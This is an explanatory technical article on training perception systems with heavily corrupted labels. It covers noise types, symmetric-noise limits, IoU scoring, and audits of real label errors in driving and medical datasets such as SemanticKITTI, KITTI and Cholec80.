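# Training perception systems on labels that are up to 90 percent wrong

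## Label noise and the perception tasks it affects

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train or test a machine learning model. It matters for perception systems because they learn mostly from labelled examples, and some of those labels are wrong. These systems turn camera images, laser scans or medical pictures into a description of what is there. To find out how much label noise they can tolerate in training, researchers deliberately corrupt a dataset's labels, in some experiments as many as 90 percent of them, and measure how well the trained model performs. In *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to three-dimensional driving scenes with OccNL, a benchmark (a fixed dataset with fixed scoring rules) that they describe as the first of its kind.

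### Learning from labels in a driving scene

When a person is about to step out from behind a parked van on a residential street, an approaching car's cameras capture the side of the van, the road, and perhaps a shoulder and one leg. The software that plans the car's speed and steering needs the shape beside the van identified as a person and the space behind the van marked as free or occupied. *Generative Semantic Scene Completion* (2026) states that a vehicle cannot plan using only the surfaces its sensor detects.

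In supervised learning, engineers give the model many pairs of an input x (the camera images) and a label y (the correct answer). The model outputs a probability for each possible class. A loss function turns the gap between those probabilities and the label into a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters, step by step, to lower the average:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

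That formula treats right and wrong labels the same. If a scene with a person in it is labeled "empty", training pushes the model toward "empty" for that scene. In their survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training set with any ratio of corrupted labels and then did poorly on new data.

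Perception is safety-critical when its output affects an action that can injure someone. In the street scene, the car does not brake if the system fails to detect a person, and it brakes hard in front of the traffic behind if the system detects someone who isn't there. Li and colleagues name collisions and phantom braking as dangers of broken predictions, but they measured neither, because they scored predictions against recorded data without a planner or brakes. In medicine, the output informs a diagnosis, and classifying a sick patient as healthy can delay treatment.

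### What one label is in four tasks

In image classification, one label covers a whole image. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for handling label noise on seven medical datasets, including retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. Labelling such images takes expertise, and doctors differ in experience and judgement.

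Object detection involves locating objects as well as classifying them. Each label consists of a box around an object and a class name, so it can be wrong in more ways than a class name alone. The box may have the wrong class, be half a metre too far to the left, surround nothing, or be missing.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a scan from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. *SemanticKITTI* (2019) provides point labels for recorded drives. Even its rare class "motorcyclist" has more than 100,000 labelled points. Many of those points lie on the same few riders, so one misjudged object can make many labels wrong at once.

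Semantic occupancy prediction, or semantic scene completion, also fills in the space that no sensor captured. The software divides the space around the vehicle into voxels, small cubes that are the 3D counterpart of pixels, and predicts whether each one is empty and, if not, what kind of thing fills it. Each label is the class of one voxel. In the version of SemanticKITTI that Li and colleagues used, the volume measures 51.2 by 51.2 by 6.4 metres and each voxel is 20 centimetres wide, so a scene has 256 × 256 × 32, or about 2.1 million, voxels. Each belongs to one of 19 occupied classes or to "empty". The 3,834 training scenes contain roughly eight billion voxels in total.

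Eight billion voxels are too many to label by hand, so software generates the labels. *SSCBench* (2023) describes how the software overlays many labelled LiDAR scans, using the recorded sensor positions, and divides the dense result into voxels. This procedure assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so a moving car leaves a trail of "car" voxels along its path, in places that were empty when the camera image was taken.

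### Symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

In a transition matrix T, the entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j, and each row adds up to 1. Some papers transpose the matrix. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the true classes in columns. Here are two illustrative matrices for three classes.

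| True class | Symmetric: car | Symmetric: person | Symmetric: empty | Class-dependent: car | Class-dependent: person | Class-dependent: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Person | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Empty | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Symmetric noise gives every example the same chance of being mislabeled and makes each wrong class equally likely. With C classes and a noise rate η, the diagonal entries of the transition matrix are 1 − η and all the others are η/(C − 1). The left half of the table uses η = 0.30. Researchers like symmetric noise because it takes one line of code to implement and one number to specify, but real annotators rarely make errors this way.

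In class-dependent noise, error probabilities depend on the true class but not on the individual input. In the right half of the table, a person is labeled "empty" a quarter of the time, while empty space is almost never labeled as a person. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators mistaking trucks for automobiles in low-resolution images. Many papers call this noise "asymmetric". The synthetic "occupancy-asymmetric" noise in OccNL is also class-dependent, because occupied voxels change class at the full noise rate and empty voxels at a thousandth of it.

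With instance-dependent noise, the error probabilities depend on the individual input. Suppose half of the person voxels in a dataset belong to people close to the car, and their label probabilities are 0.02 for car, 0.96 for person and 0.02 for empty. The other half belong to distant, partly hidden people, and their probabilities are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.48. The averages are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, which is the class-dependent row in the table. That row is wrong for both groups, and it doesn't show that the voxels of distant people are more likely to be labeled "empty" than "person". Describing this noise correctly requires a separate matrix T(x) for each input x, in the notation of *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021).

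To imitate such errors in medical images, Ma and colleagues train a network on clean data and record the wrong classes to which it assigns relatively high probability for each image. They then draw each image's flip rate at random around the target noise rate and choose any wrong label from those classes. A mislabeled skin lesion therefore tends to get the name of a disease it resembles.

The type of noise can matter as much as the amount. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 35 percent of the training labels wrong. Training on the whole set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy on clean test images from 82 to 89 percent under symmetric noise, from 76 to 89 percent under class-dependent noise, and from 74 to 83 percent when the wrong labels sat in clusters of similar pictures. Under instance-dependent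 noise that mislabelled the pictures most similar to another class, accuracy went from 77 to 76 percent. As examples accumulate, the correct labels outweigh errors that have little to do with how a picture looks, but errors that follow its resemblance to another class persist because they form a pattern that the network can learn. This is one small dataset with artificial noise, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to distant pedestrians.

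All of these descriptions assume that the true class is one of the known classes. If an image shows something outside those classes, any label for it is wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) calls this open-set noise.

### Two meanings of "90 percent"

A noise rate is the share of labels that the corruption procedure selects. Papers differ in how they change a selected label. Under one convention, the label always moves to another class, so a noise rate of 90 percent makes 90 percent of the labels wrong. Under the other, the procedure redraws the label from all classes, including the true one, so some selected labels stay correct by chance. *NLNL* (2019) calls the first convention "symm-exc", because it excludes the true label, and the second "symm-inc", because it includes it.

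Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion. If the procedure redraws a share p of the labels over C classes, the share that ends up wrong is p(C − 1)/C. For a stated rate of 90 percent:

| Number of classes | Wrong labels if selected labels always move | Wrong labels if selected labels are redrawn |
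|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | 85.5% |

Whether selected labels are always changed to another class or redrawn at random from all classes makes a modest difference with 20 classes, but with three it can determine whether the true label is still the most common. Suppose 90 percent of labels are selected. If they are always changed, a person is labeled "person" 10 percent of the time and given each of the two wrong labels 45 percent of the time. If they are redrawn, a person is labeled "person" 40 percent of the time and given each wrong label 30 percent of the time. For symmetric noise with C classes, the true label is the most common only while the share of wrong labels is below (C − 1)/C.

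The literature often fails to distinguish two procedures for adding symmetric label noise. One changes every selected label to a different class, while the other redraws it from all C classes, so it may stay correct. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) correctly gives the probability of each particular wrong label as the noise rate divided by C − 1 for the first procedure and by C for the second. Cordeiro and Carneiro print the first formula for both. "90 percent symmetric noise" in a results table may therefore mean different proportions of wrong labels, and readers can tell which only from the description of the procedure.

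In OccNL, a selected voxel always moves. The 90 percent setting makes about 90 percent of the occupied voxels wrong, but only about 0.09 percent of the empty ones, which make up the great majority of a street scene.

### How IoU and mIoU score a prediction

Plain accuracy is nearly useless when most of the space is empty, since a model that answers "empty" everywhere will score well. Researchers use intersection over union (IoU) instead, the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their combined extent. For one class, a true positive (TP) is a voxel of that class that the model gets right. A false positive (FP) is a voxel that the model wrongly assigns to the class, and a false negative (FN) is a voxel of the class that the model misses. Then

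IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average of the IoU values over all occupied classes, leaving out "empty". Occupancy papers also report an IoU without the "m", which treats all occupied voxels as one class and so measures only whether the model knows where there is something.

Take an invented scene of 10,000 voxels.

| True class | Predicted car | Predicted person | Predicted empty | Total |
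|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 720 | 0 | 260 | 980 |
| Person | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Empty | 216 | 5 | 8,779 | 9,000 |

For cars, TP is 720, FP is 4 + 216 = 220 and FN is 260, so IoU is 720/1,200, or 60 percent. For persons, TP is 10, FP is 5 and FN is 4 + 6 = 10, so IoU is 10/25, or 40 percent. The mIoU is 50 percent. For occupied space as a whole, the four person voxels that the model classified as car count as correct because they are occupied. TP is 734, FP is 221 and FN is 266, so IoU is 734/1,221, or 60.1 percent.

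If the model answers "empty" wherever it used to answer "person", the IoU of occupied space falls by only 0.6 points, to 59.5 percent (724/1,216). If it answers "car" in those places instead, the IoU does not change.

The drop in mIoU from 50 to 30 percent is this large only because the scene has two occupied classes. If the other classes keep their scores, losing one class entirely lowers mIoU by that class's IoU divided by the number of classes, and a partial loss lowers it by less. With 19 classes, the same 40-point loss on persons would lower mIoU by 2.1 points. The other classes' scores can also change slightly. For example, if the wrong answer is "car", the car's IoU would fall from 60 to 59.3 percent.

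Real scores for people are much lower than 40. When trained on uncorrupted labels, the model that Li and colleagues tested reached an IoU of 5.93 percent for persons and 13.23 percent for bicyclists, with an mIoU of 13.85 percent. By the same arithmetic, missing every person would lower its mIoU by 0.31 points, and missing every bicyclist would lower it by 0.70. A modest improvement on trucks or parking areas could offset either loss.

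The IoU of occupied space is even less sensitive to errors in rare classes. *Vision-based 3D Semantic Scene Completion via Capture Dynamic Representations* (2025) gives the class shares in SemanticKITTI as 39.3 percent for vegetation, 15.3 percent for road and 0.07 percent for persons. The shares add up to 100 without the empty class, so they evidently refer to occupied voxels. Changing every correctly detected person voxel to "empty" moves it from TP to FN and does not change the denominator. If persons are equally rare in the test scenes, the IoU can fall by at most 0.07 points.

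Models also tend to predict rare classes badly. *Generative Semantic Scene Completion* reports a correlation of 0.80 between the log frequency of a class and the IoU that an earlier method achieved on it. Some researchers now publish a separate average for under-represented classes, such as the "tail mIoU" in *VoxSAOR* (2026). To judge performance on pedestrians, though, readers need the score for that class.

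### Sensor noise, corrupted inputs and wrong test labels

Label noise changes the label y and leaves the input x intact. Sensor noise affects the input, as when rain scatters the laser or darkness blurs the camera image, though the label may still be correct. Sensor noise can also cause label noise, because voxel labels come from laser scans.

Corrupted inputs at test time are also a separate problem from label noise, because they affect a model only after training. SemanticKITTI-C, which appears in *Vision-based 3D Semantic Scene Completion via Capture Dynamic Representations*, applies six kinds of weather and lighting corruption to the validation images. A good score on it is evidence of robustness to conditions such as fog or darkness, but doesn't show whether a model can learn from wrong labels. Nor does resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered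 slightly to make a trained model fail.

Wrong labels in the test data are also label noise, but they distort the score rather than the model. *VoxDet* (2025) shows a SemanticKITTI validation scene with wrong labels on a moving car. An earlier method that had overfitted to such labels reproduced the error and got a higher IoU for "car" than a more plausible prediction did.

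## How wrong the labels in real perception data are

Researchers measure the errors in a dataset by relabeling it more carefully and comparing the two versions. In widely used driving datasets, they have mostly found misplaced boxes and unlabeled objects. Objects labeled as the wrong class are much rarer.

### Boxes out of step with moving vehicles

A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 milliseconds per turn, so it measures different parts of a street at different moments. Datasets give all the boxes from one turn the same timestamp. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during a turn, and the laser points that hit it can lie well ahead of or behind its position at the timestamp. An annotator who fits a box around those points puts it in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues,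 2026) reports this error in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in one of the team's own. In one Argoverse 2 scene, the box fits points recorded 30 milliseconds after the timestamp. At 30 metres per second, that delay alone would shift the box by 0.9 metres.

Their correction starts from the original boxes and searches for the track (position, heading, speed, turn rate and acceleration at each timestamp) with the lowest total penalty. One penalty applies when the object departs from smooth motion, modelled as a constant turn rate and acceleration between timestamps. For another, the method moves each laser point to where it would have been at the timestamp, given the estimated motion, and penalises boxes that leave points outside or fit them loosely. A much weaker penalty pushes boxes away from the recording car, because the laser hits the near side of an object and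 a box that matched its far side to those points would sit too close to the car.

The computation is slow, so they corrected only ten sequences per dataset, and for Argoverse 2 they picked the ten with the fastest traffic. Among objects moving at 3 metres per second or more, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. Most errors were smaller. The standard deviation of the errors along the direction of travel was about 0.45 metres in Argoverse 2 and 0.85 metres in MAN TruckScenes.

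The corrected boxes contain 18 to 30 percent more of the motion-adjusted points, but this is weak evidence because the method optimises for it. The pattern of the errors is more convincing, because careless drawing would not produce it. The errors lie mainly along the direction of travel and grow with speed. The boxes tend to sit too far forward in Argoverse 2, where the sensor records all points after the timestamp, and too far back in the other two datasets, where the laser sweeps over most of the traffic before the timestamp. Nearby vehicles are affected as much as distant ones.

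Justo Miro and colleagues tested how such errors affect a benchmark. They scored a published detector, VoxelNeXt, on the Argoverse 2 validation set, then randomly displaced the validation boxes by amounts matching the measured errors and scored it again. Its average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. VoxelNeXt had taken the lead from an earlier detector, FSD, which scored 28.2, so the drop was about twice the lead. On the benchmark's composite score, the drop was 4.3 points and the lead was 0.3.

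Errors of this size could therefore change a ranking, though the experiment doesn't show that they have, because FSD was never scored on the displaced boxes and might have lost just as much. The random displacements also differ from the real errors, which are systematic. A detector trained on boxes that sit too far forward may learn to put its own boxes there, and the benchmark will count them as correct. Testing whether the ranking changes would require a fully corrected dataset, which doesn't exist yet.

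### Missing objects in detection benchmarks

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled images from two street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, over three rounds that each added objects missed earlier. Other annotators drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box, so every object has a probability for each class instead of a single class. The table gives the errors found as a percentage of the number of original boxes. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 80 percent.

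| Dataset | Missing: all | Missing: clear | Poor box: all | Poor box: clear | Wrong class: all | Wrong class: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets. That is true across all objects, but among the clear ones, poor boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

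KITTI's 57.4 percent should be read with caution, because its makers deliberately left objects unlabelled in "don't care" regions and the new annotators labelled them. In a separate check of sampled images, experts found that 41.5 percent of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 percent in Cityscapes had no original box. The new labels still missed 11.6 and 3.8 percent, respectively. In an expert check, 1.4 to 3.9 percent of the sampled objects had the wrong class, with margins of error of up to 2.5 points. These rates are somewhat higher than those in the table.

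Detectors trained on the original labels mostly scored lower on the new ones. Their order changed little on COCO but considerably on KITTI, although the paper calls the rankings "largely stable" overall. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L, which was tuned on that dataset, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions and was not tuned on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The tuned detectors had probably learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out.

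An earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), covers only the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, with most "don't care" objects left out, 228 had no box and 156 had a poor one. The reported error rate ranges from 18 percent, based on 206 errors on pedestrians whom annotators identified with high agreement, to 49 percent, based on 862 errors on pedestrians of any size, anywhere in the image. Counting only the clearly identified pedestrians who are at least 40 pixels tall and outside the excluded regions leaves 129 errors, or 13 percent by the same formula. The rate depends on which pedestrians the dataset was supposed to label, but an approaching car has to detect a pedestrian whether or not KITTI's rules required a box.

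Software can help find such errors by comparing a detector's predictions with the labels and sending the disagreements to people for review. In the pedestrian audit, this method missed up to 44 percent of the errors on people at least 25 pixels tall, and up to 66 percent with no minimum size. When annotators reviewed labels by answering only whether a box held a pedestrian, they introduced more errors than they removed.

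Ranking the detector's disagreements with the labels by its confidence worked better than specialised error-finding tools on the real errors in all four relabelled datasets. The tools had looked better on artificial errors. One likely reason is that artificial errors occur in different proportions from real ones. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) released 459 real errors from Cityscapes with *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, but they trained their error-finding network on artificial errors, which they made by deleting labels, changing their class and inventing new ones, each with equal probability. In the relabelled Cityscapes boxes, missing objects outnumber wrong classes by about sixty to one.

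### Trails and other faults in occupancy labels

Occupancy labels also contain the trails that moving objects leave when software overlays many LiDAR scans. The overlay formula in *SCPNet* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrects each scan for the recording car's movement but not for the movement of other objects.

Li and colleagues describe the standard SemanticKITTI labels as a fusion of the 70 following scans. At ten scans a second, those scans span seven seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 70 metres. *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* (2020) points out that a model would have to predict where the traffic is about to drive to reproduce these labels perfectly. *MotionSC* (2022) adds that moving objects hide parts of the scene, which then have no usable labels.

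*SemanticKITTI* already contained the information needed to remove the trails, because its annotators gave moving objects separate classes from parked ones. Xia and colleagues draw a box around each moving object's points in the current scan and mark any voxels of the object's class outside the boxes as unlabelled. *Sparse Single Sweep LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation via Learning Contextual Shape Priors* (2020) reports a test that fused only five scans for each moving object instead of 70. Segmentation improved by just 0.2 percent, which the paper attributes to the small share of moving objects in the data. Li and colleagues give that share as less than 5.21 percent of voxels. The trails will therefore hardly affect an average over all classes or voxels, although the objects that leave them include pedestrians and cyclists.

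*VoxDet* shows how long the trails get. Its method counts the unbroken run of same-class voxels extending from each car voxel in each of six directions. A real car is normally less than 30 voxels (6 metres) long, but many labelled "cars" are longer than 100 voxels. Others are shorter than five because they are isolated voxels. In training, the method ignores car voxels whose run reaches 30 in any direction.

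The paper gives no percentage of wrong voxels, but the lengths imply a local rate. In a run of 100 voxels, at most about 30 can belong to the car, so at least about 70 percent of the labels are wrong. If a 5-metre car drives the full 51.2 metres of the labelled volume and appears in every scan, 90 percent of the "car" voxels along its path are wrong.

Some faults are unrelated to traffic. *nuCraft* (Zhu, Wang and Li) examines occupancy labels derived from the nuScenes driving dataset. The dataset's recorded vehicle positions are inexact and lack a height value, so the overlaid scans don't line up and the road surface comes out too thick. Only some scans are labeled, and the software infers the rest, which makes the edges of the road noisy. Some objects are missing altogether.

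Zhu and colleagues re-estimated the vehicle positions, rebuilt the surfaces and compared the resulting road and sidewalk voxels with a detailed map. The overlap (IoU) was 78.3 percent, against 71.2 percent for OpenOccupancy, an earlier set of labels with the same voxel size. Neither figure can be converted into an error rate, because the laser and the map don't cover exactly the same area, but the seven-point gap suggests that the older labels contained many avoidable errors.

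### Automatic labels and medical video

When a trained network also supplies the class names, its mistakes enter the labels. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians, compares its generated voxel labels with human annotations in 400 frames from CODa, a dataset recorded on a campus. The main source of error in the static scene is mismatched categories. The network had learned the classes of Cityscapes, so it labels areas marked "short vegetation" in CODa as either "terrain" or "vegetation", depending on the surroundings. Such a mismatch can affect most of a category even if the network performs well elsewhere.

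The rules of an automatic pipeline can also exclude small objects. *UniLiPs* (2026) treats a LiDAR point as moving if it matches nothing in a map of the static scene and at least two other such points lie within a metre. This rule removes stray points, but it must also remove a distant pedestrian whom the laser hits only once or twice.

In the KITTI pedestrian audit, one detector found 186 of the 330 pedestrians whom the original annotators had missed or boxed badly, and another found 260. Using either detector to correct the labels would have left roughly 21 to 44 percent of these errors uncorrected, depending on the detector.

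People who review automatic labels tend to confirm what they are shown, so their review helps less than one might hope. In the 2026 relabelling, suggesting a class to annotators raised its average probability by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC. There was no such effect in KITTI.

Medical labels are harder to audit with a crowd because checking them takes clinical training. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find suspicious labels in Cholec80, a set of 80 videos of gallbladder operations in which every frame is labeled with a surgical phase. They trained a model on some of the videos, saved it after each round of training, and averaged the loss of the saved versions on each frame of other videos. A frame with a wrong phase label had a higher average loss than a correct frame 92 percent of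 the time. When two phases had changed places, the figure was 78.5 percent.

The researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the test does not measure how many of Cholec80's own labels are wrong. They also warn that rare phases and unusual operations get high scores, so a hospital that deleted every high-scoring frame would lose correct labels for its least typical patients.

### Distance from uniform 90 percent noise

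None of these audits found an overall error rate near 90 percent. The highest figures come from KITTI, where 41.5 percent of visible objects had no box and 49 percent of pedestrians had either no box or a poor one. Both figures include people and vehicles that the dataset's rules excluded. Wrong class names, the kind of error simulated in most noise experiments, stay below about 4 percent.

Most real errors label an object as background or, in the case of trails, empty space as an object. The 90 percent setting in OccNL instead spreads the wrong labels of person voxels evenly over 19 other labels, so each of these gets less than 5 percent and "person" is still the most common label at 10 percent. If annotators overlook 60 percent of distant pedestrians, the most common label for such a pedestrian is "background", even though the noise rate is lower.

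In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) corrupted 10 to 70 percent of the labels in two satellite image datasets and tried three methods of filtering out the wrong ones. Uniform errors were the easiest to filter, and errors spread over several classes were nearly as easy. When the errors were concentrated in a few class confusions and the noise rate was high, filtering sometimes failed to reduce the noise. A method that works with 90 percent uniform noise may therefore still fail at the lower rates found in real data.

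In parts of a dataset, though, error rates can come close to 90 percent, such as along the path of a moving car or in a category that an automatic labeller doesn't know. KITTI's guidelines set a minimum height of 25 pixels, so most pedestrians below that height may have no label. Ambiguous search terms could cause similar error rates in web data. If someone collects pictures of the bird by searching for "crane" and nine in ten show construction machinery, 90 percent of the labels are wrong.

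Mislabelling a very small share of a dataset can make 90 percent of a rare class's labels wrong. In SemanticKITTI, as noted above, vegetation makes up 39.3 percent of occupied voxels and persons make up 0.07 percent. If every person voxel were labelled correctly but 1.6 percent of the vegetation voxels were labelled "person", only about 0.6 percent of all occupied voxels would have the wrong label, but 90 percent of the voxels labelled "person" would be wrong.

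## How much wrong labelling learning can survive

A model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the true class is still the most common label for each kind of input. If the errors are spread evenly over many classes, the true class can remain the most common label even when nine labels in ten are wrong. If the errors favour one class, far fewer of them are enough to make that class more common than the true one.

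### The limit for evenly spread errors

Let η be the share of wrong labels and K the number of classes, the letter that papers on this limit use. Under symmetric noise, the true label is the most common as long as its probability exceeds that of each wrong label:

1 − η > η/(K − 1)

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms with η gives

η < (K − 1)/K

The limit is the same for inputs whose class is uncertain, such as a dark shape that is a person with probability 0.6 and a post with probability 0.4. Let p(k) be the probability that the input belongs to class k, and q(k) the probability that its noisy label is k. An input has the label k either because it belongs to class k and kept its label or because it belongs to another class and its label moved to k. Therefore

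q(k) = (1 − η) p(k) + (1 − p(k)) η/(K − 1) = η/(K − 1) + s p(k), where s = 1 − Kη/(K − 1)

The noise adds the same constant to every class's probability and shrinks every difference between classes by the same factor s. As long as s is positive, the most probable class is also the most probable label, and s is positive when the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) completes the proof with an older result that a suitably trained network's estimates of the label probabilities converge to the exact values as the number of examples grows without limit. Such a network ends up choosing the same classes as one trained on clean labels, and training it does not require knowing the noise rate.

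The table shows what a stated noise rate of 90 percent does under the two conventions for changing a selected label.

| Number of classes | Limit on wrong labels | Always moved: true label | Always moved: each rival | Redrawn: true label | Redrawn: each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 95% | 10% | 4.7% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

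With two classes and half of the labels wrong, the labels carry no information about the true class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) quotes Angluin and Laird, who for this reason restricted their 1988 analysis to lower noise rates.

With ten classes, the same thing happens at 90 percent if every selected label moves to a different class. All ten labels are then equally common for every input, and no method can learn anything from them. If a paper reports good accuracy on ten classes with "90 percent symmetric noise", either the procedure redrew the selected labels from all ten classes, which left some of them correct, or the model had another source of information.

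OccNL has 20 classes if "empty" counts as one. With that many, the correct label can still be more common than any single wrong one, even when every label selected for corruption is changed, because the wrong labels are divided among the 19 other classes.

Above the limit, s is negative and the order of the classes reverses, so the true label becomes the rarest. The transition matrix can still be inverted there, although Priebe and colleagues state that it can be inverted only below the limit. The three-class calculation in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) fails only when exactly two-thirds of the labels are wrong. If 90 percent of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, swapping them all leaves only 10 percent wrong. But the engineer has to know to swap them, because the noisy data look just like data with 10 percent noise and the class names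 exchanged.

Simple models come close to the theoretical limit on wrong labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a logistic regression on two classes of artificial data and a small network on MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits. Both models kept nearly their full accuracy until the share of wrong labels was close to the limit, which is 50 percent for two classes and 90 percent for ten. Their accuracy then collapsed.

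Larger networks do worse than the theorem suggests. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) proves that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, tolerates symmetric noise up to the same limit. Several earlier papers had said it doesn't, because it lacks a symmetry property that guarantees tolerance. Novello and Tonello point out that a loss can be tolerant without that property.

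Yet in their comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain cross-entropy reached about 93 percent accuracy with clean labels, 86 percent with 20 percent noise and only 59 percent with 80 percent noise. The proof is about the best possible solution for the whole distribution of labels, but a large network with a limited training set can lower its loss by memorising the wrong labels instead. Most training methods for noisy labels address this problem.

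### The price in data

Below the limit, more examples can make up for wrong labels. For two classes, Angluin and Laird multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Compared with clean labels, a learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples when 10 percent of labels are wrong, 6 times as many at 30 percent, 25 times at 40 percent and 2,500 times at 49 percent.

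The factor is a square because of the way averages behave. Take a loss that is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Van Rooyen and Williamson correct it so that its average over noisy labels equals the original average over clean ones:

corrected loss = (loss − η)/(1 − 2η)

At 40 percent noise, the corrected loss is −2 or 3 instead of 0 or 1. These values are five times as far apart, so the average over a sample varies more. Random fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so an upper bound on the error shows that 25 times as many examples are enough to make up for the wider spread. A lower bound that applies to every learning method guarantees only that at least 1/(1 − 2η) times as many are needed, where η is the noise rate. At 40 percent noise, that is 5 times as many. The number needed for a given problem may lie anywhere between these two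 bounds.

For more than two classes, s replaces 1 − 2η. With 20 classes and 90 percent always-moved labels, s is 1/19, which gives a factor of 19² = 361. If the labels are redrawn instead, s is 1/10 and the factor is 100. These figures are rough, and an actual network may need more or fewer examples.

Information theory gives another estimate. Assume 20 equally likely classes. Before seeing any label, the uncertainty about the class is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and a clean label removes all of it. After an always-moved label at 90 percent noise, the remaining uncertainty is

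0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(19/0.9) = 4.29 bits

The label has therefore supplied 0.03 bits. A redrawn label supplies 0.09 bits, three times as much at the same stated noise rate.

If each noisy label adds only 0.03 bits, it takes at least 145 independent noisy labels of one object to establish its class as firmly as one clean label does. Choosing the most common label takes more, about 400 by a normal approximation, to identify the true class 95 percent of the time.

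Voxel grids supply many labels per object, which can help a network learn even when most labels are wrong. If each voxel's error is independent of its neighbours', a network that recognises a set of voxels as one object can average over their labels. But an annotator who mistakes a pedestrian for a bush mislabels all of the pedestrian's voxels, so having many voxels doesn't help.

Noise also makes it harder to tell a good model from a bad one if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. Toner and Storkey show that under symmetric noise

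error on noisy labels = η + s × error on clean labels

When models are scored on noisy labels, the better model still gets the better score on average, but the gap shrinks. With 20 classes and 90 percent always-moved labels, a perfect model has an error of 90 percent, and a model that is wrong on one input in five has an error of 91.05 percent. The 20-point difference in their true error has shrunk to about one point. On a test set of 10,000 labels, chance alone moves each score by about 0.3 points.

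### A hundred random labels for every correct one

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on extreme noise. The researchers kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images and added more and more examples with random labels, which could be correct by chance. The table shows the highest noise level on each dataset. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

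| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Correct labels in total | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% |

On MNIST, only 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. The true class was only one percentage point more common among the labels than each wrong class. The CIFAR-10 result is very close to the ten-class case with 90 percent of labels redrawn.

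Accuracy also depended on the network's architecture. At the highest noise level on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40 percent, while a network with four convolutional layers reached 91 percent. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the one that worked best.

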